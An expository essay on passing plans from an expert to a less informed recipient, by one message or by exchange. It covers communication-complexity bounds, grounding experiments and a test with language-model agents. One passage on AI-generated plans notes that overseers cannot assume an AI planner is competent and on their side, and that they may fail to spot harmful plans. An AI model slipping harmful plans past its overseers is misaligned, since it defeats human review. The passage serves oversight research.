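# One-Shot and Interactive Communication of Plans from an Expert to a Less Informed Agent

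## The two ways of passing on a plan

A plan is a description of actions meant to reach a goal, such as a recipe. Some plans also cover circumstances that may not arise. The recipient, who has to act on the plan, often knows less than the expert who made it. The expert can pass the plan on in two ways. In one-shot communication, the expert sends a single message of any length and hears nothing back. In interactive communication, messages go both ways, so the expert can adapt later messages to the recipient's replies. Either party may be a person or an AI system. The question is whether a recipient can understand, follow and judge a plan as reliably from a single message as from an exchange and, where that fails, what the single message fails to convey.

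### The pump experiment

Researchers have studied both ways of passing on a plan by watching people explain how to assemble a toy water pump. Cohen, Fertig and Starr (1982), in *Dependencies of Discourse Structure on the Modality of Communication*, had 25 students, the experts, each instruct another student, the apprentice, in assembling the pump from a dozen pieces: tubes, caps, valves, a plunger and a spout. Five pairs worked face to face, five by telephone and five by typing on linked terminals. Another five apprentices had only a recording of their expert's voice, and the last five had only a written text. The experts had learned the task the day before from a sheet that contained only commands. They built the pump as often as they wished, then practiced their explanation on a research assistant who already knew how the pieces fitted together.

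An expert can write out the assembly instructions on paper or talk an apprentice through them by telephone, with neither able to see the other's table. Mistakes can go unnoticed even by telephone, which looks like the safer choice. *Reference Identification and Reference Identification Failures* (Goodman, 1986) describes one such call. The expert wanted a small red valve placed in an outlet of the main tube. The apprentice put it into a hole in the base instead and said "all right". The expert then remarked that the piece fits loosely, which was also true of the wrong hole. When the next piece, the spout, had to go over the same opening, the apprentice asked only which end of the spout to use. The expert answered, and the apprentice forced the spout onto the wrong part.

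In one face-to-face session, the expert gave an instruction that fitted three different holes, and the apprentice started to put a red peg into the wrong hole. The expert saw this, said no, and named the right place. Both experts had a channel for replies, but the replies differed in how much they revealed.

### Four arrangements

Replies can help at two points, before the recipient starts work and during it, which gives four arrangements.

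With only the sheet, the novice gets one message and can't reply. If "the little hole" could mean either of two holes, the novice has to guess which one.

Suppose instead that the novice reads the sheet, calls the expert with questions, and builds only after the call. The call clears up whatever the novice found confusing on the sheet, but it doesn't correct misreadings the novice didn't notice or solve problems that appear only during building.

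An expert could also send the sheet without discussing it first, then watch the assembly by camera and point out mistakes. Using the wrong hole then wastes a few seconds. But the expert has to notice the mistake, and in work where mistakes are harder to undo than in assembling a toy pump, the correction may come after the damage is done.

The most interactive arrangement allows questions beforehand and feedback throughout, as when the expert stands at the novice's table. Cohen and colleagues tested only the two ends of this range. The sheet and the recording allowed no reply, while the other three media allowed replies from start to finish. Their study therefore cannot show how much of the benefit of talking comes from questions in advance and how much from correction along the way.

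Daeglau, Getzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Communication*, count an exchange as interactive if information flows both ways, each party responds to the other, both are aware of each other, and their timing is linked. A lecture to a silent audience meets these criteria, because nods and puzzled faces are replies that can change the lecture's pace. A delay announcement over a station loudspeaker does not, because passengers' reactions have no effect on it. An exchange of letters only weakly meets the timing criterion, but it is interactive in the simpler sense that the second letter can answer a question about the first.

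### Following, understanding and judging

Following a plan means carrying out its steps as the expert meant them, so that the pieces end up in the right places. Understanding it means knowing why the steps work, such as that the red valve has to go into its outlet before the spout because the spout then covers the opening. Judging it means deciding whether anyone should carry it out, which depends on whether the steps would produce a working pump and whether anybody wants one.

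A recipient can manage one of these without the others. An apprentice who is told to put the little black ring into the large blue cap may do so with no idea what the ring does. Goodman traces many confusions to this gap, because the expert knows how the parts function while the apprentice has to rely on features such as shape. The apprentices in the pump study could take instructions even though they did not know at the outset that they would be assembling anything. An engineer might read the sheet, see that the spout goes on before the valve, and reject the plan without assembling anything.

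Some understanding of a plan makes it easier to follow, because someone who knows what a step is for can choose between two readings of a vague instruction. *The Interaction of Principles and Examples in Instructions* reports an experiment with instructions for a computer text editor, written generally enough to cover many tasks. The results suggest that giving a reason for part of the procedure can help beginners when the instructions contain no example, or one that does not match their task.

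A method of passing on a plan can suit one purpose and fail another. Short commands by telephone, with a check after each, suit a novice who only has to follow the plan. But the novice never sees the whole plan in one place, and so is poorly equipped to judge it. A long written plan with diagrams and reasons gives a reviewer far more to work with, but it may overwhelm a beginner who just wants to know which blue cap to pick up.

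### Common ground, rounds and bits

Common ground is what two parties both know and know that they share. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting and also believe that they both expect it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Geurts (2024) imagines Betty emailing Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. The two men then have the same information without knowing that they share it. If she emails them jointly instead, her visit becomes common ground between them.

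On the telephone, one pump expert could speak of "the small blue cap we talked about before" because both parties remembered talking about it. The writer of an instruction sheet can also refer back to an earlier line, but cannot know whether the reader picked up the right cap the first time. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define grounding as the process by which people establish that one of them has understood the other well enough for their current purposes. They divide each contribution into a presentation phase, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it, perhaps by saying "okay", making a fitting next move, or just continuing to pay attention. An instruction sheet has only the presentation phase. A telephone call has both, but a listener can sincerely accept an instruction they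 have misunderstood, as the apprentice with the misplaced valve did when saying "all right".

A round is one message followed by a reply. The sheet of paper involves no rounds, but when an expert typed an instruction to fit the blue cap over the end of the tube and the apprentice typed back "done", that was one round.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so *n* bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. Singling out one of the pump's 12 pieces takes four bits, since three bits distinguish only 2³ = 8 things and four distinguish 2⁴ = 16. All 12 pieces can be fitted in 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders, a number between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so 29 bits are enough to specify one order.

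The same number of bits can take different numbers of rounds. The expert could send the 29 bits in a single message, or the novice could extract them through 29 yes-or-no questions, one per round. Both counts also assume some common ground. Four bits identify a piece only if both parties have the same numbered list of pieces. In a typed session without such a list, an expert asked for the quarter-inch "post", the apprentice did not understand, and the expert tried again with "the red piece, with the four tiny projections".

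### Conversation or text

Cohen (1984), in *The Pragmatics of Referring and the Modality of Communication*, uses the same typed session to show how an expert can use a reply. Before the misunderstanding, the session had gone smoothly, and the expert had given plain assembly commands, leaving the apprentice to work out which piece each one meant. Afterward, the expert slowed down and made sure that the apprentice had found a piece before saying what to do with it. When that went well, the expert switched to commands like "take this and attach it", and then returned to plain assembly commands for the rest of the job. Cohen compares this to changing gear. The writer of a sheet has to set the pace of every step in advance, and it will be too slow for some readers and too fast for others.

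The main argument for conversation is that the expert can find out what this particular recipient lacks and supply it. It is hard to tell from the pump study how much this improves results, because a telephone carries a voice as well as allowing replies, and a sheet of paper does neither. Voice makes a difference by itself, since requests to find a piece made up 35% of the 288 requests that experts made by telephone but only 10% of the 134 they typed, although both media allowed replies. Cohen also cites earlier experiments by Chapanis and colleagues, in which teams solved problems twice as fast by voice as in writing while using twice as many words. But an unpublished analysis by Fertig, also cited by Cohen, found no significant difference between media in how often misunderstandings occurred, though with five pairs to a medium it could easily have missed a modest difference. Experiments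 with recorded instructions better isolate the effect of the reply, because the listener hears the words but cannot answer.

The argument for text starts from two properties that Clark and Brennan list. The reader and third parties can reread a written message, and the writer can revise it in private before sending it. On the telephone, a long pause suggests that something is wrong, so speakers use imperfect phrases and correct them afterwards. Listening is generally easier than reading, but Clark and Brennan acknowledge that complicated instructions and abstract arguments may be easier to read.

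One of Goodman's face-to-face sessions shows a drawback of composing a plan aloud. The expert had the apprentice fit the spout and screw on the base, then realized that the red valve should have gone in first. The expert began the correction with a half-finished word for a plastic part, and the apprentice started to unscrew the wrong one. An expert writing the instructions might have caught the omission while rereading the draft, before anyone acted on it. If not, a novice following the written instructions would have finished with a valve left over and nobody to ask about it.

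Text is also easy to test. Someone can give the same sheet to ten novices, count the pumps that work, and rewrite the line that caused mistakes. A telephone call happens once, and its success may be due largely to the expert's skill with that apprentice.

Daeglau and colleagues write that face-to-face interaction is typically more persuasive, and better at changing attitudes, than communication through computers, and they credit the richness of real-time engagement. This persuasiveness does no harm to a novice who only has to follow an honest and competent expert. It is a risk for someone deciding whether to accept the plan, because a live speaker can notice a doubt and talk the listener out of it whether or not it was sound. A writer may also choose words to persuade, but cannot adjust them after sending the message, and a second reader can examine exactly what the first one saw.

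The two media may suit different work. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) draws on a theory by Dennis and colleagues that separates conveying information from converging on a shared view of what it means. Converging benefits from a medium in which people can respond to each other immediately, but conveying doesn't require one. Dennis and colleagues conclude that people communicate better when they use several media for a task. For the pump, this would mean having a sheet to read as well as the expert on the line.

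### Plans that come from AI systems

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, care about this choice because an AI system might produce a plan that its overseers could not have made. The overseers, meaning the people or systems that decide whether to accept its output, could not safely assume, as the pump apprentices could, that the expert was competent and on their side. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online post that retells a conversation with John Wentworth, imagines asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. A thoughtful but optimistic researcher proposes to inspect the plans and discard the harmful ones. According to the post, the researcher may be unable to tell which plans are harmful, and may have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Commenters disputed whether curing cancer is hard enough for this argument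 to apply. For AI agents that already spend money and alter files, Bansal and colleagues add a more everyday requirement, that users have ways to check that they have understood what the agent plans to do and that the agent has understood what they want.

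## How much a message must contain when the expert cannot ask what is needed

By telephone, the pump expert can find out that the apprentice is stuck on the red valve, but the writer of the instruction sheet has to cover every detail that might cause trouble. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures how much longer this makes the message. In its models, researchers count the bits that pass between two parties who each hold part of the information, want the same result and follow an agreed procedure without error. Nobody misunderstands or lies in these models, so any advantage of conversation comes from one party learning what the other knows or needs.

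### Looking up one entry

In the INDEX problem, the expert holds a table of *K* yes-or-no entries and the recipient needs one of them. For example, the table could be a manual that lists 1,024 error codes and says whether each one means the machine needs servicing, and the recipient's machine could be showing code 613. If the recipient can ask, it sends ten bits to name the code, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the expert sends one bit to answer, for a total of 11. For a table of any size, the number of bits is log₂ *K*, rounded up, plus 1.

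If the expert doesn't know which code the machine shows, the message must work for every code. Sending the whole table takes 1,024 bits, and no shorter message always works. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables but only half as many 1,023-bit messages, so an expert limited to 1,023 bits would have to send the same message for two different tables. Those tables differ on at least one code, and a recipient whose machine shows that code will get the wrong answer for one of the tables. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) uses the same argument for a related problem, in which the parties want to know whether two sets share a member.

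The expert can send a shorter message if the recipient may sometimes be wrong. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reproduces a proof from David Woodruff's lecture notes that limits how much shorter. Suppose the entries are independent coin flips and the recipient may be wrong a third of the time. The recipient then lacks at most 0.918 bits of information about each yes-or-no entry, so the message must supply at least the other 0.082. This holds for every entry because the recipient might need any of them, so the minimum for a table of 1,024 entries is about 84 bits. If the recipient may be wrong only once in a hundred times, the same formula gives about 940 bits. At either error rate, the message must grow in proportion to the table. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) states the bound for parties who also share random numbers,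 so shared randomness does not remove it.

Each doubling of the table adds one bit to the exchange and doubles the length of the single message. With about a million codes (2²⁰), the exchange takes 21 bits and the single message more than a million. If each entry in the 1,024-entry table were a 1,000-bit repair instruction, the single message would take 1,024,000 bits and the exchange 1,010.

These figures assume that the recipient knows which entry to ask for. The apprentice who put the red valve into a hole in the base did not know there was anything to look up, and so would have asked nothing. INDEX therefore gives the value of asking the right question, which is the most that being able to ask can be worth.

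The bound also applies to memory. If someone reads the manual in the morning and meets the error code in the afternoon, when the manual is gone, what they remember serves as the message. A recipient with a good sheet should therefore keep it at hand. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* uses this equivalence between memory and messages to show how much memory a program needs if it can read its data only once.

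### The league problem

In INDEX, the recipient knows nothing about the table, whereas in the league problem the recipient has nearly all the information in advance. *The communication complexity of functions with large outputs* (Fontes, Laplante and colleagues, 2023) traces the league problem to papers by Orlitsky from 1990 and 1991. A league has 65,536 teams, each with a different 16-bit name. The expert heard which team won last night's game but not which team it beat. The recipient knows which two teams played but missed the result.

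The recipient knows which two of the 65,536 teams played and needs only one bit to learn which of them won. The expert knows the winner but not which two teams played, and must send 16 bits if no question is allowed. If two teams shared a message, a recipient who knew that those two had played each other could not tell which had won. Every team therefore needs its own message, and 65,536 different messages take 16 bits.

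An exchange takes five bits, whereas a single message takes 16. The recipient compares the 16-bit names of the two teams that played and finds a position where they differ, such as the ninth. Sending that position to the expert takes four bits, because there are 16 positions. The expert replies with the ninth bit of the winner's name, and the recipient can then identify the winner. *Communication Complexity* (2010) calls this the NBA problem and gives the general rule that, with 2ⁿ teams, one message needs *n* bits and an exchange needs log₂ *n* + 1.

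Telling the expert which distinction matters saves the 11 bits. Agnihotri and Nuggehalli point out in *Energy Conscious Interactive Communication for Sensor Networks* that if the radio had said "the first team won", and the recipient had heard the two teams named in order, one bit would have been enough without any question. The parties would then have had a shared way of referring to the teams.

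An expert can replace a question by answering it in advance. *Round elimination in exact communication complexity* (Briët, Buhrman and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest case. If the recipient would have asked one yes-or-no question, the expert sends both replies and the recipient uses the one that fits, which doubles the length of the expert's part. Ten such questions would require 1,024 replies, and a plan that branches on events grows in the same way. *Communication Complexity* uses a related argument to show that interaction can never save more than this exponential factor. A five-bit exchange can go only 32 ways. The expert could list all 32 and mark those that fit what the expert knows, and the recipient could then pick the only marked one that also fits what the recipient knows. A five-bit exchange can therefore never replace a message that has to be longer than 32 bits.

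When the recipient can say at the outset what is missing, one question before the expert writes saves nearly as much communication as unlimited back-and-forth. Orlitsky's *Worst-case interactive communication I: Two messages are almost optimal* (1990) covers problems like the league, in which the expert holds one item and the recipient has a shortlist that contains it. As Briët and colleagues restate the result, one message from the recipient and one reply never need more than about four times as many bits as the best possible exchange. Naor, Orlitsky and Shor later lowered the factor to about three by allowing four messages, and Briët and colleagues found shortlist problems for which nobody can do much better.

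### Chains of questions

Often the recipient cannot say at the start what information is missing, because the second question depends on the answer to the first. For example, when an expert helps someone find a fault in a machine by telephone, the expert knows which test should follow each reading and the recipient can see the readings, but neither knows in advance which tests they will run.

Pointer chasing is the mathematical version of this problem. Each party has a list of *n* numbered entries, and each entry gives the number of an entry on the other party's list. The chain starts at the first entry on the expert's list. If that entry is 7, the recipient looks up entry 7 and finds 52, then the expert looks up entry 52, and so on until both know where the chain ends after *k* steps. The parties can finish in *k* messages of log₂ *n* bits each if they take turns announcing the next number.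 For lists of about a million entries (2²⁰) and a chain of four steps, that is four messages of 20 bits, or 80 bits in total.

Removing a single message greatly increases the number of bits the parties must send. *Rounds in communication complexity revisited* (Nisan and Wigderson, 1993) describes a problem that requires exponentially more communication with *k* − 1 messages than with *k*. For pointer chasing, *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) proves that a procedure with one message too few must send at least *n*/8 bits if it never makes a mistake. In the example, that is 131,072 bits, about 1,600 times as many as in the full conversation. The increase occurs because one party must now send information about the next step before knowing where the chain will land, which turns that step into an INDEX problem.

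Parties who accept a small risk of error can do better on long chains. In *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024) describe a method devised by Nisan and Wigderson. Before the chase begins, the parties send each other a random sample of 10*n*/*k* entries from their lists. Over *k* steps the chain will very probably hit one of these entries, which lets them skip a message. The method uses on the order of (*n*/*k* + *k*) log *n* bits, and Mao and colleagues proved that no method with one message too few can do much better.

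A longer chain needs a smaller sample. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* that the penalty nearly disappears once the number of steps reaches the square root of *n*, or about 1,000 for lists of a million, because the conversation is by then so long that the sample adds little to it. The penalty is steep when the chain is short and the lists are large. This would usually be the case in fault-finding, since a technician might run five or six of the thousands of tests that a manual describes.

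### Where a reply saves little

Other results favor a single message, most notably David Slepian and Jack Wolf's 1973 theorem about a sender who does not know what the recipient already has.

For example, an expert might know the correct settings of three switches, each up or down. The recipient has an old note of the settings, and both know that at most one switch has changed since. The expert, who has never seen the note, sends two bits, one indicating whether switch 1 matches switch 2 and the other whether switch 1 matches switch 3. Any such message fits two arrangements, which differ in all three switches. Only one of them can be within one change of the old note, so the recipient can tell which is correct. Even an expert who had the note would need two bits, because there are four possibilities: no change, or a change to one of the three switches.

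The Slepian–Wolf theorem applies even when the expert's and recipient's knowledge is related only statistically. Entropy, written *H*(*X*), is the average number of bits needed to convey *X*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average still needed when the recipient already knows *Y*. An expert with a long series of *n* independent items can convey all of them in one message of about *nH*(*X*|*Y*) bits, with a small chance of error (Kozachinskiy, 2015, *On Slepian–Wolf Theorem with Interaction*). An expert who could see everything the recipient knew would need about the same number. The expert needs to know only how the two parties' information is related on average.

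In the league example, the theorem lets the expert avoid most of the extra bits needed when it cannot ask who played. Suppose the expert has the winners of 1,000 matches, in order. Naming them takes 16,000 bits, while a five-bit exchange for each match takes 5,000 in total. The expert and recipient can instead agree in advance on 1,020 random sets of positions in the full list of names, written in bits. The expert then reports whether each set contains an odd or even number of ones. The recipient knows who played, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists of winners are possible. A wrong list passes each check half the time, so the chance that any wrong list passes all 1,020 is below 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. One message of 1,020 bits can therefore replace the 1,000 exchanges, using about a fifth as many bits. The same method works for one match, where ten checks leave the recipient unsure about once in a thousand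 times, but certainty requires the full 16 bits.

None of this shortens the INDEX message, because the theorem concerns an expert who wants to convey everything to a recipient who already has part of it. The owner of the broken machine has none of the manual and wants only one line.

The theorem also depends on long series. Kozachinskiy notes that it has no counterpart for a single item sent in a single message. Recipients differ in how much they lack, and over a long series the differences average out, but an expert who writes once for one unknown recipient must allow for one who knows little. Even very short replies from the recipient restore the saving. In Kozachinskiy's procedure, the expert sends checks in batches, and after each batch the recipient returns one bit, meaning "enough" or "more". The procedure uses an average of *H*(*X*|*Y*) + 2√*H*(*X*|*Y*) + log₂(1/*ε*) bits plus a constant,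 where *ε* is the accepted chance of error. If the recipient lacks 100 bits on average and accepts one error in a thousand, the average is about 130 bits plus the constant. A plan written for one person is a single item of this kind, while a manual printed for thousands of similar readers is closer to the long series.

Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel either, even if the sender learns exactly what arrived. Capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can get information through a channel with as few errors as desired, and a memoryless channel corrupts each symbol independently of the others. For example, if a line loses half of all bits at random and the recipient reports each loss, the expert can resend every bit until it arrives, which takes two transmissions per bit on average. Without reports, the expert can mix the bits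 into a longer coded message from which the recipient can work out the missing ones, and for long messages this also takes about two transmissions per bit.

Feedback still makes the expert's job simpler, since resending is much easier than designing a code. Agnihotri and Nuggehalli note that feedback reduces the complexity of communicating without changing capacity. The theorem also assumes that the noise is random. If errors can fall in any pattern, a one-way binary code fails once they can reach a quarter of the bits, but *Binary Codes with Resilience Beyond 1/4 via Interaction* shows how to exceed that limit with one short message from the recipient. More important for plans, Shannon's expert already knows what to send, and the feedback reports only what got through. This describes a typist at a linked terminal with a bad connection, but an expert who does not know which valve is causing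 trouble has the INDEX problem, which remains even when transmission is perfect.

### Misjudging what the recipient expects

People shorten what they say by relying on what the listener is likely to expect. "The little hole" is a good description if the listener first thinks of the hole the speaker means. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai, Khanna and Sudan (2011) worked out how much longer a message must be when the two parties' expectations differ and the expert does not know exactly how.

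In this scheme, the expert and the recipient share a random dictionary, which gives every possible message an endless string of random bits as its name. The expert sends the beginning of the intended message's name. The recipient picks the message that seems most likely among those whose names begin that way. The expert must send enough of the name for the recipient to pick correctly.

Let *α* be the largest factor by which the parties' probabilities for the same message can differ. The recipient can think another message likelier than the true one only if the expert gives it at least 1/*α*² of the true message's probability, because the parties can differ by a factor of *α* on each of the two messages. If the expert gives the true message probability *p*, there can be at most *α*²/*p* such rivals, because probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Ruling them out takes about log₂(*α*²/*p*)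 bits, which equals log₂(1/*p*) + 2 log₂ *α*. The first term is the number of bits needed if the parties had the same expectations, and the second is the number added by the uncertainty. The second term is four bits if their estimates may differ by a factor of four, and about 20 if they may differ by a factor of a thousand.

That small addition protects against misunderstanding, which explains why a little redundancy helps so much in written instructions. But the expert has to know how far apart the two sides' expectations might be. An expert who assumes they differ by a factor of four when they differ by a factor of a thousand may send too little, and the recipient will pick the wrong message with no sign of an error, as happened to Goodman's apprentice with the misplaced valve.

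### Language models with a manual

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested several of these ideas on language models. They gave copies of a model different pieces of evidence, limited how much the copies could send, and had another copy read the messages and give the answer. Because they generated the cases from known probabilities, they could calculate the best possible answer and check whether an error came from missing information or from poor use of the information available.

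In the opening example, a customer has ordered one of two types of connector. One agent knows which type was ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent's honest estimate that the delivery is correct is 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can determine whether the delivery is correct by telling each other the types.

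In a fuller version, the delivery also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature. The best formula for combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a reader who received the facts got all 60 right. The two Qwen models in the main experiments had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the 16 errors came from sending probabilities instead of facts. Probabilities were enough when three agents each read a separate, imperfect sensor on one machine. Combining them gave the exact joint estimate, as long as the formula counted any shared inspection only once. This worked because each sensor reading is evidence by itself, whereas half of a connector match is not. An expert who reports only that it is 90% sure a plan will work may leave out the one fact that, together with something the recipient knows, would show that the plan will fail.

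The second task was INDEX itself. One agent had a manual of 16 or 64 error codes with a yes-or-no decision for each, and another knew which code had come up. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the manual had to send a single message instead, they answered 74 correctly. Chu and Shen reran the same cases with both agents knowing the code from the start, and a single message was enough to get all 100 right. The 26 errors therefore came from the sender not knowing which code had come up.

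The single message in this test was inefficient. It listed entries in the form "E017=1", and only seven fit within the limit, so the reader received the entry it needed in 29 of 100 cases and had to guess in the other 71. A complete list took 124 tokens for 16 codes and 460 for 64. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the single message also scored 100 out of 100.

A more compact format had the same effect without raising the limit. Chu and Shen wrote the decisions in a fixed order as hexadecimal digits, each covering four entries. The full table and the code in question took at most 33 tokens, and the reader answered all 50 sampled cases correctly, the same result as with asking first. The INDEX bound still held, since the message contained every entry, but tables of these sizes were short enough to send in full.

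The chance to ask first helps only if the recipient uses it. A smaller model, Gemma, left the code out of 32 of 50 exchanges, mostly by sending an empty message, and answered 35 cases correctly, compared with 37 with the single message. The reader was correct in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. The smaller Qwen model also occasionally left out the code, and the reader then usually gave a wrong answer with complete confidence instead of reporting that the code was missing.

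### From sending to reading

Chu and Shen then enlarged the table to 1,024 entries. In theory, this size requires 11 bits for the exchange and 1,024 for the single message. In hexadecimal, the whole table and the code took no more than 251 tokens, and the message arrived complete. But the larger Qwen model read it correctly in only 22 of 25 cases, while asking first gave 25 of 25. To use the table, the reader had to find one digit among 256 and then unpack it into four decisions. The first runs allowed the reader 4,096 tokens of reasoning. When Chu and Shen raised this limit to 32,768 and kept the message the same, the reader got all 25 right. Three errors in 25 cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the second run makes it clear that the errors came from the limit on reasoning, because the reader had received all the information both times.

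On the 1,024-entry table, asking first cut the message from 244 tokens per case to 28, but it took three model calls instead of one and about eight times as much computation. Someone who pays by the token might prefer to send the long message to a patient reader.

Communication complexity theory counts the bits sent, but for most plans, sending them now costs almost nothing. The 1,024-entry table takes up 128 bytes, and even the expert's full list in the pointer-chasing example, a million entries of 20 bits, fits into a 2.6-megabyte file. An expert who cannot ask what is needed can therefore usually send everything that might be. The recipient then has to find the one entry that matters, or follow a chain of entries through the file, so the recipient does work that a question would have saved the expert. How much the recipient can read and use correctly therefore limits a one-shot plan. If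 a person also has to check the plan, their capacity to do this is much harder to increase than a model's token limit.

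## Understanding with and without feedback

People can misunderstand a message that arrives intact, whereas in communication complexity an intact message is assumed to be understood. Goodman's apprentice heard every word about the red valve and still put it into the wrong hole, so a clearer connection would not have helped. Psychologists have studied how people in conversation catch such errors, and how much worse instructions work when the speaker gets no reply.

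### Settling on a meaning

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argue that people in conversation work together to establish which object a phrase refers to. To ground a phrase, one person presents it and the other decides whether it is good enough. If it isn't, the two of them repair, expand or replace it until both accept it, and only then go on. Many theories of language instead use what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call the literary model, which treats the speaker as if they were writing to a distant reader. In that model, the speaker produces a phrase that picks out the object, and the listener works out which object it is.

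They studied the process with 12 tangrams, black figures that look vaguely like people or animals. A director had the figures in a set order and had to get a matcher on the other side of a screen to arrange the same figures in that order. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time, and could talk as much as they liked. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the sixth round called it "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and matchers put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

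In the first round, listeners accepted only 18% of the figures with an "okay" after a single description. By the last round, this had risen to 84%. Someone writing an instruction sheet is always in the position of a first-round speaker, and has to find a description that works without hearing which ones failed.

A listener can prompt a speaker to repair a description without saying what is wrong with it. When one director called a figure the rabbit, the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh". The director then added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and the matcher accepted that.

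Familiarity with the figures only partly explains why the descriptions got shorter. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shorten their descriptions over time only if the listener can reply. Without a reply, a speaker cannot know that "the ice skater" is now enough for the listener to identify the figure.

### Reading an instruction back

A listener may not notice that someone has spoken, may notice but not catch the words, or may catch the words but not what they mean. Clark and Brennan distinguish these states from understanding, and argue that before going on, people look for positive evidence that the listener has understood, not just an absence of complaints. An "okay" is the easiest kind to give, but it shows only that the listener noticed someone had spoken.

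Repeating a message is better evidence of understanding than saying "okay". Clark and Brennan describe British calls to directory enquiries in which customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. There are 100,000 five-digit numbers, so a customer who has misheard one will almost certainly repeat a different number from the one the operator gave. In another conversation, someone taking down an address repeated "forty-nine" as "forty-one", and the other person corrected it immediately. If the listener had only said "okay", the wrong house number would have gone uncorrected.

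The method works best when information is given in small pieces, because people can hold only a limited amount in memory. The operators always split numbers of seven or more digits into groups, and people who dictate recipes by telephone also pause to let the listener catch up.

Word-for-word repetition shows only that the listener heard the words. The pump apprentice could have repeated the instruction about the valve perfectly and then reached for the base. The apprentice needed to describe the hole in different words to expose that mistake, such as by asking, "The one in the base?" Clark and Brennan report that listeners do this spontaneously. When one speaker mentioned a young gentleman from the park, the other asked whether that meant Joe Wright.

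Reading back is about the least feedback that can still catch an error. It takes one return message, so two people can do it by letter. The expert has to compare that message with what they meant and reply if something is wrong. Replying even when nothing is wrong is safer, because silence might only mean that the expert hasn't read the message.

### Ten Lego models

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured what happens when the speaker gets no feedback. A director had a model of six to eight Lego blocks that the builder could not see, and had to get the builder to copy it from loose blocks. Each pair built ten models, none of which looked like a familiar object. In 28 pairs, the director and builder sat at the same table and talked freely. For 14 of these pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director. Ten other directors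 recorded their instructions on tape, knowing that someone would build from them a week later. Their ten builders could stop and rewind the tape as often as they wanted.

The best comparison is between the tapes and the pairs with the barrier, because neither group of directors could see the blocks. With the barrier, 5% of the models were wrong, compared with 39% of those built from tapes. The error rates for individual blocks were 0.8% with the barrier and 12.5% with tapes. The most accurate pair with a tape did only as well as the least accurate pair that could talk.

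The instructions seem to have been the main problem. With the worst tape, the builder got all ten models and 53% of the blocks wrong. Clark and Krych gave the same tape to a second builder, who got nine models and 47% of the blocks wrong. One tape and one extra builder are too few to show how much of the difference between pairs came from the directors, but the second builder's similar results make it unlikely that the first was simply careless.

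Feedback between models may account for part of the difference. After each model, the experimenter showed the talking pairs any mistakes they had made, so their directors learned whether their descriptions were working, while the directors on tape never found out. However, the talking pairs made so few mistakes that there was little to correct.

Taping also took more time than conversation when there was only one builder. Directors took an average of 274 seconds to record the instructions for a model, and builders took 245 seconds to follow them, for a total of 519 seconds. A conversation across the barrier took 183 seconds, or 366 seconds of the two people's combined time. On these figures, a tape used by three or more builders would take less total time than separate conversations, but all of them would be working from the same instructions, good or bad.

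Seeing the blocks mostly saved time. Without the barrier, pairs took about 90 seconds per model instead of about three minutes, but they made nearly as many mistakes, with five models wrong out of 140 compared with seven. This suggests that being able to reply prevented most of the errors and that watching made replies quicker. On video, builders often held a block above where they thought it belonged and waited for a yes or no. Directors broke off mid-sentence to answer, typically within half a second.

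Pairs with the barrier had to put all this into words. One builder asked whether the director meant the yellow blocks "closest to the green", then mentioned that the green block was still not attached. In one model that Clark and Krych timed closely, pairs with the barrier spent 21% of their time checking blocks that were already in the right place, compared with 5% for pairs without it.

A director could also give more weight to a builder's actions than to the builder's words. One builder answered "m-hm" to an instruction to take the green piece but did not reach for it, so the director repeated the instruction in more detail. Goodman's expert was on the telephone and had only the apprentice's "all right" as evidence of understanding.

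### Why experts over-explain on tape

Directors who recorded their instructions on tape gave builders instructions that did not work, but saying more does not reliably solve this problem. In *The Effects of Interaction on Spoken Discourse*, Oviatt and Cohen (1989) returned to the pump sessions to compare the five pairs using the telephone with the five using tape. The experts on tape described pieces and actions more often and at greater length than those on the telephone, and they repeated themselves more.

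The extra description often came at the wrong moment. On the telephone, experts usually described one piece, then another, and then said how to join them. On tape, they often told the novice to attach a piece and then went on describing it. Some introduced a piece as if it were already familiar and then started again, as in "the L-shaped clear plastic tube, another tube, there's an L-shaped one". The novice then has to decide whether the expert means one tube or two and, if it's one, whether the later description adds to the first or corrects it.

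Experts on the telephone knew when to stop explaining because the novices kept confirming that they understood. A confirmation came every 5.6 seconds on average, and asking for and giving confirmations took up 18% of the talk. Experts who recorded their instructions on tape got no confirmations. If they stopped too soon, the novice might be stuck, so Oviatt and Cohen regard the extra explanation as an understandable precaution.

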